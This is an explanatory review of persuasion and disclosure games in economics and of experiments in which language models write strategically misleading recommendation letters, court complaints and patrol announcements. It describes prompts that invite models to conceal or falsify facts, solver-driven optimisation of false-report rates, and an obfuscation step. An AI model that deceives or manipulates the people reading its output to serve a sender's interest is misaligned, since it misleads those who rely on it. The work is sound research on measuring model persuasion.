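# Language models as strategic senders in persuasion and disclosure games

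## Persuasion games and the best a sender can do

Persuasion games are models from economics in which one player, the sender, tries to influence another, the receiver, by controlling what the receiver learns. The sender knows, or will learn, a fact that the receiver does not know, and the receiver takes an action that both care about. For example, the sender could be a professor writing a reference and the receiver the employer reading it, or the sender could be a prosecutor and the receiver a judge. Their interests overlap only partly. The professor wants the employer to hire every student, the employer wants to hire the good ones, and each knows what the other wants.

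Since 2024, researchers have used large language models as senders in persuasion games, and often as receivers too. In many of these games, researchers can calculate the most that any sender could get out of a rational receiver and compare a model's result with that figure. Simpler tests of persuasiveness, such as asking people to rate a model's arguments, give results that are hard to compare because the effects of persuasion on people vary so much between domains, as Cheng and You (2025) point out in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. However, classical theory treats messages as abstract symbols, while people and language models write prose. Lin, Hossain and Chen, in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, hope that language models will help close this gap.

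### Three games, two questions

Economists call the uncertain fact the state. The receiver starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it to a posterior after reading the message. A signalling scheme is a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. For example, a sender could recommend every strong student and toss a coin for each weak one, or write the same letter for everybody.

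Commitment means that the sender must follow such a rule. In the order of play in Dughmi's *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* (2017), the sender announces the scheme, chance draws the state, the scheme produces a message, and the receiver acts on it. Because the receiver knows the scheme, they can use Bayes' rule to work out what each message implies.

The games in this literature differ in whether the sender can commit and whether the receiver can check what a message asserts.

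| Game | Can the sender commit? | Can the receiver check the message? | What the sender is free to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian persuasion | Yes | No need to: the announced scheme generates it | Choose how much the messages reveal |
| Cheap talk | No | No | Send any message in any state |
| Verifiable disclosure | No | Yes | Withhold evidence, but not falsify it |

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) named the game with commitment and gave it its standard form. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) had earlier studied cheap talk, in which messages are non-binding and don't directly affect payoffs, and found that in equilibrium the sender reports only roughly where the truth lies. For verifiable disclosure, *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) defines a message as a set of states that must include the true one. For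 example, a professor may write "strong" only about a strong student, but may write "strong or weak" about any student.

Dughmi admits that commitment may appear the most controversial assumption in the field. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention settings that come close to it, such as schools that adopt a coarse grading policy and clinical trials whose design researchers must register before they enrol a patient. They also show that the assumption can be weaker than it looks, because a sender who sees the result of an investigation in private and may conceal it does exactly as well as one who must report it, so long as the receiver knows how the investigation worked and can verify whatever the sender does report. Dughmi defends the assumption for software by noting that the operator of an automated sender can publish its source code and that outsiders can audit its messages statistically. With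 a language model, the audit is the easier of the two, since anyone with access can draw as many messages as they like.

### The recommendation letter

One example recurs through the experiments. Kamenica and Gentzkow told it about a prosecutor and a judge, Dughmi recast it as a letter of recommendation, and Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, had language models play it. In the letter version, one student in three is strong and the rest are weak, and the professor knows which are which. The employer gets +1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for not hiring. The professor gets 1 for every hire, strong or weak.

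If the professor writes nothing, the employer expects 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3 from each student it hires, so it hires nobody and both players get 0.

Suppose instead that the professor reports honestly and recommends only the strong students. The employer hires exactly those students, and the professor and the employer each earn an average of 1/3 per student.

Now let the professor go on recommending every strong student but also recommend a weak one with probability *f*. This *f* is the false-report rate, the frequency of the favourable message in the unfavourable state. Out of 300 students, 100 are strong and 200 weak, so the employer receives 100 + 200*f* recommendations, of which 100 are deserved. A recommended student is therefore strong with probability

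100 / (100 + 200*f*) = 1 / (1 + 2*f*).

The employer hires as long as this is at least one half, which requires *f* to be at most 1/2. The professor's average payoff is then (1 + 2*f*)/3, which rises with *f*, so the professor sets *f* to 1/2. The employer hires 200 of the 300 students, and the professor's payoff is 2/3, twice the payoff from honest reporting. The employer gains 100 from the strong recruits and loses 100 on the weak ones, for a net payoff of 0.

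At exactly one half, the employer is indifferent between hiring and not hiring. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour, whereas Dughmi has the professor recommend weak students with probability just under one half, for a payoff of just under 2/3. The difference is trivial in theory but will matter a good deal when someone has to estimate *f* from data.

The professor cannot gain by sometimes withholding a recommendation from a strong student. Let *h* be the share of strong students who get one, and *f* the false-report rate. The employer follows the letter only if *h* ≥ 2*f*, and the professor then earns (*h* + 2*f*)/3. Raising *h* increases this payoff directly and allows a higher *f*, so *h* should be 1. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) gives the general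 answer. If a share *p* of students is strong, and *p* is at most one half, the best false-report rate is *p*/(1 − *p*) and the professor earns 2*p*. The same formula applies to the original courtroom version. With a prior of 0.3 that a defendant is guilty, the prosecutor's best investigation leads a perfectly rational judge to convict 60 percent of defendants, although the judge knows that 70 percent are innocent.

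### What the employer gets out of it

The employer's expected payoff is 0 with no letter, 1/3 with an honest letter and 0 with the one that is best for the professor. That last letter is still informative, since a recommendation raises the probability that the student is strong from 1/3 to 1/2 and a refusal lowers it to zero. But the information doesn't help the employer. After a refusal it does not hire, just as it would not have without a letter, and after a recommendation hiring and not hiring have the same expected payoff.

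The optimal scheme leaves the employer no better off than having no letters, because the professor has fitted it to that employer's hiring threshold. An employer with slightly different payoffs, for whom a bad hire cost 0.8 instead of 1, would benefit from the same letters. Hiring blind would still lose money, but following the letters would earn about 0.07 per student.

The optimal letter is also a coarsening of the honest one in an exact sense. Suppose a secretary receives the honest letters and knows nothing else about the students. The secretary passes on every recommendation unchanged, but tosses a coin for each refusal and replaces it with a recommendation on heads. The result is the optimal scheme. Nobody can recover the honest letters from it, because "recommended" now covers both strong and weak students.

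The statistician David Blackwell devised the standard test for comparing how informative two signaling schemes are. One scheme is at least as informative as another if adding noise to its messages can produce the other's messages. In that case, no receiver, whatever its payoffs, can do better with the noisier messages. The test does not rank every pair of schemes. For example, it does not rank the optimal letters against those of a timid professor who recommends half of the strong students and no weak ones. A recommendation from the timid professor proves that a student is strong, while a refusal under the optimal scheme proves that a student is weak.

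The professor recommends some weak students, and the appendix on this game in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts the word "lie" in quotation marks. That seems right, because although half of the recommendations are undeserved, the employer knows this and forms correct beliefs on reading one. Li and colleagues call the false-report rate the "probability of lying". The phrase is a fair enough description of the letter's text, but it describes the effect on the reader only when the reader does not know the scheme.

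### Why no scheme earns more than two thirds

The calculation above considered letters with two possible messages. A real letter can contain any words, but a larger vocabulary does not help the sender against a rational receiver. The reason has to do with the receiver's beliefs.

The receiver's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior whatever scheme the sender uses. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this Bayes plausibility. It means that a sender can spread beliefs out but cannot raise them on average. Under honest letters, the employer's belief that the student is strong goes to 1 a third of the time and to 0 otherwise, which averages 1/3. Under the optimal letters, it goes to 1/2 two thirds of the time and to 0 otherwise, which also averages 1/3.

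Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so some scheme can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. In that scheme, the probability of a message in a given state is the posterior for that state times the message's overall probability, divided by the prior for that state. The probability of a recommendation is therefore (1/2 × 2/3) / (2/3) = 1/2 in the weak state and (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/3) = 1 in the strong state, which is the scheme already found.

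The sender's problem can then be drawn as a graph, with the employer's belief that the student is strong on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the professor's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is zero for beliefs below one half, where the employer does not hire, and one for beliefs of one half or more. A straight line runs from the bottom left corner to the top of the step at one half, then continues flat to the right. At a belief of 1/3, the line is at height 2/3.

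The string is the concave closure of the payoff, the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's central result is that the curve's height at the prior is the best payoff the sender can achieve. The same drawing shows the payoffs from the other two schemes. With silence, the belief stays at 1/3, where the payoff is zero. With honesty, the belief moves to either 0 or 1, so the expected payoff lies on the straight line from the bottom left corner to the top right, which has height 1/3 at the prior.

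The vertical distance from the payoff curve up to the string is the most the sender can gain by communicating. Cheng and You base their measure of a language model's persuasiveness on this quantity. Their persuasion gain is the sender's payoff after communicating minus the payoff at the receiver's prior. In the letter game the payoff at the prior is zero, so the gain equals the payoff. If 60 percent of students were strong, the employer would hire everyone without a letter, so the professor would already earn 1 and could gain nothing by writing one. A low gain can therefore mean that the sender persuades poorly or that no gain was possible.

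The shape of the payoff curve also determines when honesty is best. Full disclosure is optimal if the curve is convex (bends upward throughout), which Dughmi notes is the case when sender and receiver have identical payoffs. Silence is optimal if the curve is concave (bends downward throughout), as it is when one's gain is always the other's loss. Most interesting cases lie in between, and in these full disclosure can be worse for the sender than silence. In another of Dughmi's examples, a company must choose one student from a large group, each equally likely to be weak, a short-term achiever or a long-term achiever. The company values these types at 0, slightly over 1, and 2. The students' adviser, who is soon up for tenure, gains only if the company picks a short-term achiever. Silence gives the adviser an expected payoff of 1/3. Full disclosure gives almost nothing, since the company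 will nearly always find a long-term achiever to hire. Recommending a short-term achiever whenever there is one, without explaining why, gives almost 1. The company follows the advice because it slightly prefers such a student to an even chance of either other type.

An optimal scheme never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If two different letters both lead the employer to hire, the professor can merge them into one and the employer will still hire. Finding the best scheme is then a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely when there are few states. But when the receiver has many options whose qualities are independent and follow different distributions, Dughmi and Xu proved that no efficient algorithm can compute the sender's best payoff, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. For this reason, most experiments with a known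 exact optimum are small.

### The same professor without commitment

Without commitment, the professor cannot persuade the employer to hire anyone. If a particular letter would lead the employer to hire, the professor would send it for every student. The letter would then carry no information, so the employer's belief would stay at 1/3 and the employer would not hire. Both players therefore get 0 in this cheap-talk version of the game, the same as if the professor had sent no letters.

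Checkable evidence recovers part of the loss. Suppose the professor has a transcript that proves the student's quality and can choose whether to show it. The professor shows it when the student is strong, so an employer who sees no transcript infers that the student is weak. Each player earns 1/3, as under honest reporting. With the same students and employer, the professor therefore earns 0 if the letter is cheap talk, 1/3 if it is verifiable disclosure, and 2/3 if it is the product of a binding scheme.

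The inference from a missing transcript is an example of unravelling, an argument that Titova and Zhang trace to papers by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981. Suppose a seller's product has quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and the seller can prove which. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality it expects. If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would pay 2.5, so sellers with quality 3 or 4 do better by showing their evidence. Once they do, a silent seller must have quality 1 or 2, and the buyer pays only 1.5. The seller with quality 2 then does better by disclosing too, which leaves only the seller with quality 1 silent. The buyer therefore learns the quality in every case, even though disclosure is voluntary.

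The argument holds only if the buyer knows that the seller has evidence and treats silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. The buyer's response must also be finely graded. Titova and Zhang observe that when the buyer chooses only whether to buy, a high-quality seller may not mind sending the same vague message as some lower-quality sellers, provided the buyer still buys.

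This kind of vagueness can get the sender the same payoff as commitment. Suppose the professor can document each student's exact class rank, and the strong students are the top third. The professor can then make the true and checkable statement "This student is not in the bottom third" about the top two-thirds of the class. Half of those students are strong, which is just enough for the employer to hire them all. The professor gets a payoff of 2/3 without commitment or false recommendations. Titova and Zhang prove more generally that when the receiver has two actions and the possible states are varied enough, a sender with verifiable messages can reach the commitment payoff in equilibrium. This outcome is not guaranteed, since full disclosure is also an equilibrium of the same game. If the professor can report only "strong" or "weak", there is no such middle category, and the payoff is only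 1/3.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other communication game with the same payoffs. An experimenter can therefore treat two thirds as the upper limit even when the sender has made no commitment, as long as the receiver is rational.

### Scoring a sender from a sample of letters

To score a language model in the professor's role, an experimenter describes a strong student and a weak student to it many times each, and sorts the resulting letters into recommendations and refusals. The shares of strong and weak students recommended estimate *h* and *f*, respectively. The experimenter then computes what a Bayesian employer who knew both rates would believe after reading a recommendation, whether that employer would hire, and what each side would earn. The results for a model that recommends every strong student are as follows.

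| False-report rate | Chance that a recommended student is strong | Professor's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The sender's payoff rises steadily as its false-report rate increases to one half, then drops abruptly to zero. A model with a rate of 0.3 earns 0.13 less than the maximum because it is too honest. A model with a rate of 0.7 earns nothing because the employer ignores its letters. Overclaiming is therefore a measurable mistake, and a high false-report rate is not evidence of strategic skill. A sender unsure of its own accuracy should aim for a rate somewhat below one half.

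The cliff also makes a model's payoff hard to estimate. A model with a true rate of 0.45 has a payoff of 0.63, but in a sample of 100 letters about weak students, its observed rate will exceed one half by chance roughly one time in eight, and the calculated payoff will then be zero. Near the optimum, the two estimated rates are more reliable than the payoff computed from them.

Evaluating a model's strategy requires both rates. If a model recommends only 80 percent of strong students, it can recommend at most 40 percent of weak ones and still persuade the receiver. Recommending 45 percent of weak students would be nearly optimal if the model recommended every strong student, but here it earns nothing.

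Results also depend on how the experimenter decides which message is the favourable one. Sreenivas and Larson trained simple learning algorithms, not language models, on the letter game for 200,000 rounds at a time. The sender settled on two schemes. In the first, which is close to the optimum, it recommended all strong students and 45 percent of weak ones. In the second, it recommended no strong students and 55 percent of weak ones. The second is the same scheme with the labels exchanged, because the receiver has learned to hire the students who are not recommended. The sender averaged 0.54 over all of training, compared with the 0.63 that either scheme earns from a receiver who responds perfectly. Some of the shortfall came from trying worse options along the way. Language models have already learned what "I recommend" means in English, so a full reversal is less likely with them. A milder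 version is quite possible, in which lukewarm praise comes to work as a refusal, and an experimenter who counts it as a recommendation will overstate *f*.

All the results in the table also depend on the employer knowing the scheme. An employer who believed every letter would hire every recommended student. The best false-report rate against that employer is 1, at which the professor earns 1 per student and the employer loses 1/3. The model that scores zero in the bottom row would then be playing perfectly. Judging whether a false-report rate is too high or too low therefore requires knowing what the receiver was told about the sender and how it used that information.

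## Searching for a signalling scheme with a game solver

Li and colleagues had language models play the textbook recommendation-letter game in prose. One model plays a professor, who writes a letter about a student described in a short profile, and another plays the employer who reads it. The models' weights stay fixed, while a separate program called a game solver searches for instructions that get the professor's students hired and for instructions that help the employer interpret the letters well. This search lets the employer adapt to the professor, and the employer also sees part of the professor's instructions, so it is reasonable to compare the professor's false-report rate with the theoretical optimum of one half.

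### Strategies made of prompts

The search method comes from *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024), in which pairs of language models scheduled meetings, traded fruit and debated. There are too many possible messages to list in a payoff table, so the researchers listed instructions instead. Each player picked a tone, such as "assertive" or "submissive", and the model then wrote its message in that tone. With a handful of instructions per player, researchers can play out every pairing of instructions, average the scores and solve the resulting table like any other game.

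The procedure is known as a prompt-space response oracle, and it is a loop:

1. Start with a few prompts for each player, play every pairing and enter the average payoffs in a table.
2. Compute an equilibrium of the table, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. It is often a mixture, with each prompt used a certain share of the time.
3. For each player, search for a new prompt that does well against the other player's mixture.
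4. Add the new prompts to the table and repeat until the search turns up nothing new.

In the fruit-trading game, Gemp and colleagues began with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and a neutral instruction. "Submissive" had the highest probability in the first equilibrium. The next three passes through the loop added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". They acknowledge that a finite number of passes cannot cover all of language.

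In Li and colleagues' version, the solver may change only the writing style in the prompt, which is a category and a word to fill it, such as "Tone: positive". Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, plays both professor and employer. It also generates the students, judges the letters and, given a list of the best styles so far, proposes eight new ones at a time. To save computation, the solver keeps only the ten most probable prompts. Keeping far fewer noticeably hurt performance, while keeping more than ten to fifteen made little difference.

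### Commitment, obedience and obfuscation

The professor's prompt explains the game, gives one student's background and sets the style. It also describes the professor as self-interested and says that the letter may "conceal, confuse, or even provide some false information about the student". It adds that, for long-term benefit, the professor need not recommend everyone. The prompt therefore contains both parts of the textbook solution before the solver runs: misreport some weak students and turn down others.

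To imitate commitment, Li and colleagues copy the professor's writing style, and the probability the solver assigned to it, into the employer's prompt. In the same prompt, they tell the employer that a third of students are strong, warn it that professors may mislead, and instruct it to apply Bayes' rule. This falls short of announcing a signalling scheme, because the employer still has to guess how often a professor given the instruction "Tone: positive" would praise a weak student.

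The second ingredient is the obedience constraint, the requirement that the receiver do at least as well by following a message as by doing something else. Let *P*(*w*) be the prior probability of state *w*, π(*a* | *w*) the probability that the sender recommends action *a* in that state, and *u* the receiver's payoff. Then for every recommended action *a* and every alternative *a′*,

Σ *P*(*w*) π(*a* | *w*) [*u*(*a*, *w*) − *u*(*a′*, *w*)] ≥ 0,

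where the sum runs over the states. For a recommendation to hire, this becomes (1/3)*h* − (2/3)*f* ≥ 0, or the familiar *h* ≥ 2*f*, where *h* is again the share of strong students recommended.

A letter in prose does not always name an action, so Li and colleagues use a looser form of the constraint from *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. This version compares the receiver's usual response to a message with its response to some other message. They turn the constraint into a penalty on the professor's reward. Summing over every possible student and letter is infeasible, so they estimate the penalty from the current student and one alternative action, which a language model supplies by predicting what the employer will do.

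Such a penalty works properly only when it applies to the average shortfall over many students. Each false recommendation raises the professor's payoff by 1 and lowers the employer's by 1. If the penalty applies to each one separately, a weight above 1 deters every false recommendation and a weight below 1 deters none. A penalty on the average shortfall is zero until *f* reaches one half, and a large enough weight deters the professor from raising *f* any further.

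The third component is a step that encourages obfuscation. Li and colleagues expected a model with alignment training to have trouble hiding or blurring facts, which would slow the search. They therefore have a language model judge how much each letter conceals, and the professor revises the letter in response over three rounds. They first tried adding this judgement to the reward, but the results were poorer.

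### Three games with known answers

Besides the letter, Li and colleagues adapted the courtroom example and a police-patrol problem in which drivers decide where to speed. Speeding is worth *V* per mile to the driver, and the fine, *K*, is larger than *V*.

| Game | Prior | False report | Best false-report rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1/3 of students are strong | Describing a weak student as strong | 1/2 |
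| Courtroom | 30 percent of defendants are guilty | Describing an innocent defendant as guilty | 3/7 |
| Patrol | 2 of 3 miles have an officer | Announcing an officer on an empty mile | 2(*K* − *V*)/*V* |

The last entry applies only when the fine is less than one and a half times the value of speeding. Because two miles in three have an officer, a larger fine makes drivers obey the limit everywhere without any announcement, so the police cannot gain by making one. Li and colleagues do not give the values of *V* and *K*, so the patrol optimum is hard to check.

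The courtroom game also differs from Kamenica and Gentzkow's original, in which the prosecutor chooses an investigation and must accept what it finds. Here the prosecutor already holds one decisive piece of evidence and two ambiguous ones, and chooses how to present them. In one sample case, location data place the defendant far from the crime. The prosecutor plays this down in the complaint and suggests that the defendant might have slipped away. A judge may still work out the truth from the location data in the complaint, however the prosecutor frames them. That cannot happen in the original game, where the message carries only the information that the signalling scheme puts into it.

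Each game has one version that forces signals to be binary and one that allows free text. In the binary version, a language model rates how strongly the letter supports the student, from 0 to 1, and the program rounds the rating to 0 or 1. In the free-text version, the employer gets the letter as written. Results are averages over 20 random seeds.

With both kinds of signal, *h* reached its optimum of 1, so the professor described strong students as strong, and the senders in the other two games reported guilty defendants as guilty and patrolled miles as patrolled. Li and colleagues plot the false-report rates but don't list them. They conclude that the method captures the essentials of Bayesian persuasion with two-valued signals and does slightly worse with free text. In a separate test, they fixed the sender's strategy at either full honesty or uninformative signals, and the receiver learned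 the right response in all three games.

Those two cases are easy for an employer. The employer's refusal to hire once *f* passes one half is the professor's only constraint, so a more informative test would fix *f* at 0.3 and then at 0.7, and check whether the employer hires in the first case but not in the second.

The measured *f* also depends on how the model sorts the letters. One sample letter, for a weak student called Jane Smith, mentions her 2.1 grade average and trouble managing time, then praises her resilience and a simple calculator program she wrote. Li and colleagues present it as an example of honest disclosure. A slightly warmer letter with the same facts might be rated just above one half and count as a false report.

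Li and colleagues revised the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They removed the mention of the courtroom from the abstract and added "diplomacy with press", a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players negotiate by message. Their main claim is still that the method reproduces classical results and finds effective strategies in richer games.

### What an exploitability of 0.1 means

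Exploitability measures how much the players could gain by switching to their best responses, and it is zero at an equilibrium. In the two-valued games, Li and colleagues report that exploitability fell to about 0.1 after ten iterations, and they take this as a sign that the solver had reached the equilibrium.

With the ordinary payoffs of the letter game, low exploitability would not show that a signalling scheme is close to optimal. Suppose the professor plays the optimal scheme under commitment and the employer hires everyone with a recommendation. If the employer's behaviour stayed the same, the professor could recommend every weak student too and raise the professor's payoff from 2/3 to 1. This scheme therefore has an exploitability of 1/3. If the professor instead recommends everybody and the employer hires nobody, neither can gain by switching alone, so exploitability is zero even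 though the letters have no effect on hiring.

In the appendix, Li and colleagues replace the solver's ordinary payoffs with those of a zero-sum game, in which any gain to one side is a loss to the other, and build in the obedience constraint. They pick a target for the professor, say 0.6 per student, and test whether any scheme reaches it while giving the employer no reason to disobey. An opponent tries to show that the scheme fails one of these two conditions. In the letter game, a target of 0.6 is feasible but 0.7 is not, and repeatedly halving the interval between them leads to 2/3.

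In this modified game, overclaiming lowers the professor's payoff, so the optimal scheme can have low exploitability. But then 0.1 is no longer measured in students hired. Li and colleagues also describe it as a shrinking gap between the utility the players get and the utility at equilibrium. If the whole gap were the professor's, the professor's utility would be about 0.57, which corresponds to a false-report rate of about 0.35. That would be a fairly good result, though noticeably more honest than the optimal scheme.

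Either way, the gains come from comparing prompts that the search has found, so exploitability does not include gains from better styles that Llama never proposed.

### What the convergence result assumes

Li and colleagues state a proposition that their method returns an approximate Bayes correlated equilibrium in the one-shot games. The term covers any arrangement in which the receiver, knowing how the sender's messages depend on the state, has no reason to disobey them. In the letter game, honesty meets this condition, and so does every scheme with *h* = 1 and *f* up to one half. The proposition alone is therefore little evidence that the professor has found the best scheme, which depends on the search over targets.

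The proof relies on earlier theorems about games with a mediator, a player who passes messages to the others and can commit to a strategy. Applying these theorems requires assuming that the solver can find a nearly best response whenever one exists. The method uses a language model to suggest eight styles at a time, estimates payoffs from samples, and cuts its list to ten entries. It stops when the suggested prompts are already on the list, which may mean that no better prompt exists or that the model failed to find one. The result is therefore best read as a guarantee about an idealised version of the method.

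A mixture of writing styles might also serve as a signalling scheme. In the one-shot games, the solver picks a style without looking at the student, so the false-report rate depends on how the model writes about weak students in each style. Suppose the model recommends 20 percent of them in a frank style and 90 percent in an effusive one. Neither rate is near the optimum of one half, but the solver can reach it exactly by using the frank style four times in seven and the effusive style three times in seven.

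Mixing styles works only if the employer can't tell them apart. If strong students always get a recommendation, a frank recommendation is right 71 percent of the time and an effusive one only 36 percent of the time. An employer who noticed the difference would disregard the effusive letters, and the professor would earn 0.27, less than by being honest. Rounding each letter to a two-valued signal removes its tone, but free text leaves it in. The employer's prompt may even reveal the style, since it introduces the copied text as the style that the professor "used" for the letter. If that means the style drawn for this particular student, each style has to persuade the employer by itself, and mixing doesn't help the professor.

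### Taking the parts away

In the free-text games, Li and colleagues removed the obedience penalty, the commitment text and the obfuscation step one at a time. None of the removals changed *h* much. Removing the obedience penalty changed the false-report rate a great deal, but removing either of the others changed it little.

The commitment result is surprising, since the professor in the letter game drops from 2/3 to zero without commitment. Li and colleagues suggest that commitment arises by itself when a long-lived sender meets a series of short-lived receivers and needs a reputation. But they ran this test in the one-shot version, where the prompts contain no history and the professor has no reputation to protect. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes the same argument from reputation, and adds that reputation requires a defined system for passing on information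 about the sender. Without such a system, the sender can announce a respectable scheme and use another.

A simpler explanation is that the commitment was still there. The obedience penalty stops the professor from profiting from letters that a rational employer would ignore, and maximising the professor's payoff under that constraint is the Bayesian persuasion problem. The solver also repeatedly fits the employer's prompt to the professor's current mixture, so the employer learns something about the scheme without reading a description of it. If so, Li and colleagues removed only the announcement of the scheme. This also fits the large effect of removing the penalty.

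Recent theory identifies some cases in which a sender can do without commitment, but they depend on evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a sender who gathers information privately and chooses which results to disclose. Under general conditions, this sender can do as well as one with full commitment, even though the receiver doesn't know how many investigations the sender could run. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) finds limits to this kind of result. In its model, the sender publicly commits to one experiment, then may run others privately and report them selectively. The sender can't achieve the commitment payoff if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run, and if the sender would benefit from selective reporting after the best public experiment. Both models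 require disclosed evidence to be genuine, so they don't cover a letter that may contain invented facts.

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* independently reports a similar result for obedience. Small learning programs played the letter game with two abstract signals. Under policy-gradient methods, which adjust a strategy towards whatever has earned more reward, the employer ended up ignoring the letters. With an obedience constraint added, the same methods reached the professor's best outcome. The unconstrained methods likely failed because early letters are mostly noise, so the employer learns to disregard them, and then neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The constraint therefore seems to matter whether or not a language model is writing the letters.

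Li and colleagues conclude from the small effect of the obfuscation step that the method can learn spontaneously to withhold or deceive. "Spontaneously" is too strong, because the professor's prompt still presented false information as an option and the solver still rewarded every hire. The result does show that Llama needed little extra prompting to take up that option.

### Alignment and the wobble in honesty

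During the search in the two-valued games, *h* rose, fell and rose again. Li and colleagues considered two explanations: alignment training was pushing the model towards honesty against the game's incentives, or the professor and the employer were changing strategies in response to each other in a cycle. To test these, they repeated the experiment with an "unaligned" Llama model. The oscillation disappeared, and *h* settled at a steady level that was not always 1. They concluded that alignment causes the oscillation and also helps the model reach the optimum.

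The two models differ in more than alignment, though. The unaligned model is a community modification of Llama 3, the generation before Llama 3.1. The other model may not be aligned at all. Li and colleagues call it aligned, but they link to Llama-3.1-8B, which is Meta's name for the base model. The version trained to follow instructions has "Instruct" in its name.

A difference in how well the models follow style instructions could also produce this pattern. As the solver adds styles and shifts weight among them, *h* changes if the model's letters change with the style, but stays flat if the model writes much the same letter each time. Gemp and colleagues gave finished messages to a separate model and asked it to identify the instruction used for each one. In the debate game, it was right in 75 cases out of 100. Running the same test on both Llama models would show whether the flat line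 came from a failure to follow the style instructions.

The word "honesty" is also misleading in this comparison. Li and colleagues use it for the rate at which the professor describes strong students as strong, so a professor who recommends every student scores a perfect 1. Telling the truth about strong students serves the professor's interests, so a model willing to lie has every reason to score 1 too. An effect of alignment on honesty in the usual sense would show up in how often the professor describes weak students as strong.

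### Five rounds with the same employer

In the multi-stage version, the professor and the employer meet five times and both see the history of play. A fixed writing style is no longer enough, because a good strategy might be to build trust early and use it later. Li and colleagues use FunSearch, a method in which a language model writes and improves short programs, each of which picks a style based on the history. One of the professor's programs chooses high praise after two rewarded letters in a row if the average reward is above one half.

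Performance was clearly lower than in the one-shot games. The false-report rate fluctuated during the search and settled at a fairly low level, while *h* tended to rise. Li and colleagues interpret this as bargaining, in which the professor starts out honest, finds that deception is advantageous, and deceives less when the employer retaliates. They suggest that commitment may work like a bargain that the employer has to accept.

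A repeat employer would plausibly get more honest letters. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that an employer that cares about the future can refuse to hire anyone, even when hiring would benefit it today, to push the professor towards honesty. But the oscillation that Li and colleagues plot runs across iterations of the solver. It shows which programs the solver favoured at each stage of the search, and it could appear even if no professor changed its behaviour within the five rounds. This version also has no calculated optimum, so nobody can say whether a low false-report rate was good play or a failure to find something better.

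The sample programs give further reason for caution. In the letter game, one branch switches to a neutral tone if the professor's average reward falls below zero, which cannot happen because each letter earns 0 or 1. In the patrol game, two of the programs plan five announcements in a row and, after each one, add an invented round with random patrols, speeding and rewards to the history. Every announcement after the first is therefore based partly on events that never happened.

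### The solver's share of the work

Gemp and colleagues say that their method leaves the strategic reasoning to the solver, and this is largely true of the letter experiment. Llama suggested styles and wrote the letters, but the solver compared their payoffs and chose the mixture. The obedience penalty came from economic theory, and the idea of misreporting some students came from the prompt. The main achievement is showing that a small language model can carry out something like a persuasion scheme in ordinary prose when a solver guides it.

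Testing whether Llama could have found the scheme by itself requires running it without the solver. Gemp and colleagues compared play with and without the solver in their own games. In debates, where a win scores 1 and a loss 0, a player gained 0.106 on average by switching from no guidance to the solver's advice. Li and colleagues compare their results with the theoretical optimum and with reinforcement learning, but neither comparison shows how far from one half Llama would have been without the solver, given only the rules and a student's profile.

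### Why "lying"?

Li and colleagues call *f* the probability of lying even though the employer is supposed to know the scheme. This is partly because they draw on a definition from the literature of deception as false communication that benefits the communicator, which leaves out what the listener believes.

"Honesty" makes little sense with abstract signals because the two labels can swap meanings, as they did in Sreenivas and Larson's experiment. They also swapped in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which measures honesty as the absolute difference between the probabilities of sending signal 1 for strong and for weak students. This difference is 1 for a fully honest professor and 1/2 at the professor's optimum.

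English sentences do have meanings of their own, so the word fits better here. One of the sample letters hides a weak student's missed deadlines and makes the record look better than it is. An employer who knew the exact false-report rate would correctly put the chance that this student is strong at one half, but could still be wrong about how the student handles deadlines. The theory has only two states, strong and weak, so it counts such a letter as harmless pooling, but the details also matter to an employer who will have to work with the student.

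## Persuasion gains on opinion questions, before and after training

The letter game has a known best scheme because it has only two states and two actions. For many questions that people argue about, such as whether children under 16 should be allowed on social media, nobody can list the states or calculate a best scheme. Cheng and You (ICLR 2026) built a benchmark from such questions and used it to compare language models as senders and to train a small model. They present the work as an application of Bayesian persuasion, but some of the gains they report are larger than a textbook receiver is likely to produce.

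### Scoring a change of stance

The claims come from four collections of human arguments: debates from the website debate.org, threads from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, the Perspectrum dataset of claims and evidence, and a 2024 study by Anthropic, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. In that study, people rated their support for a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read an argument for the claim, and rated their support again. Cheng and You keep the scale and the before-and-after design but use a language model as the receiver instead of a person. The sender always argues for the claim, and the persuasion gain is the rise in the receiver's score.

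The sender gets one round in the static version and three in the dynamic version, where the receiver asks a question each round that the sender can answer in the next. The receiver is usually Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The average gains below are over 475 test instances, though the appendix counts 375.

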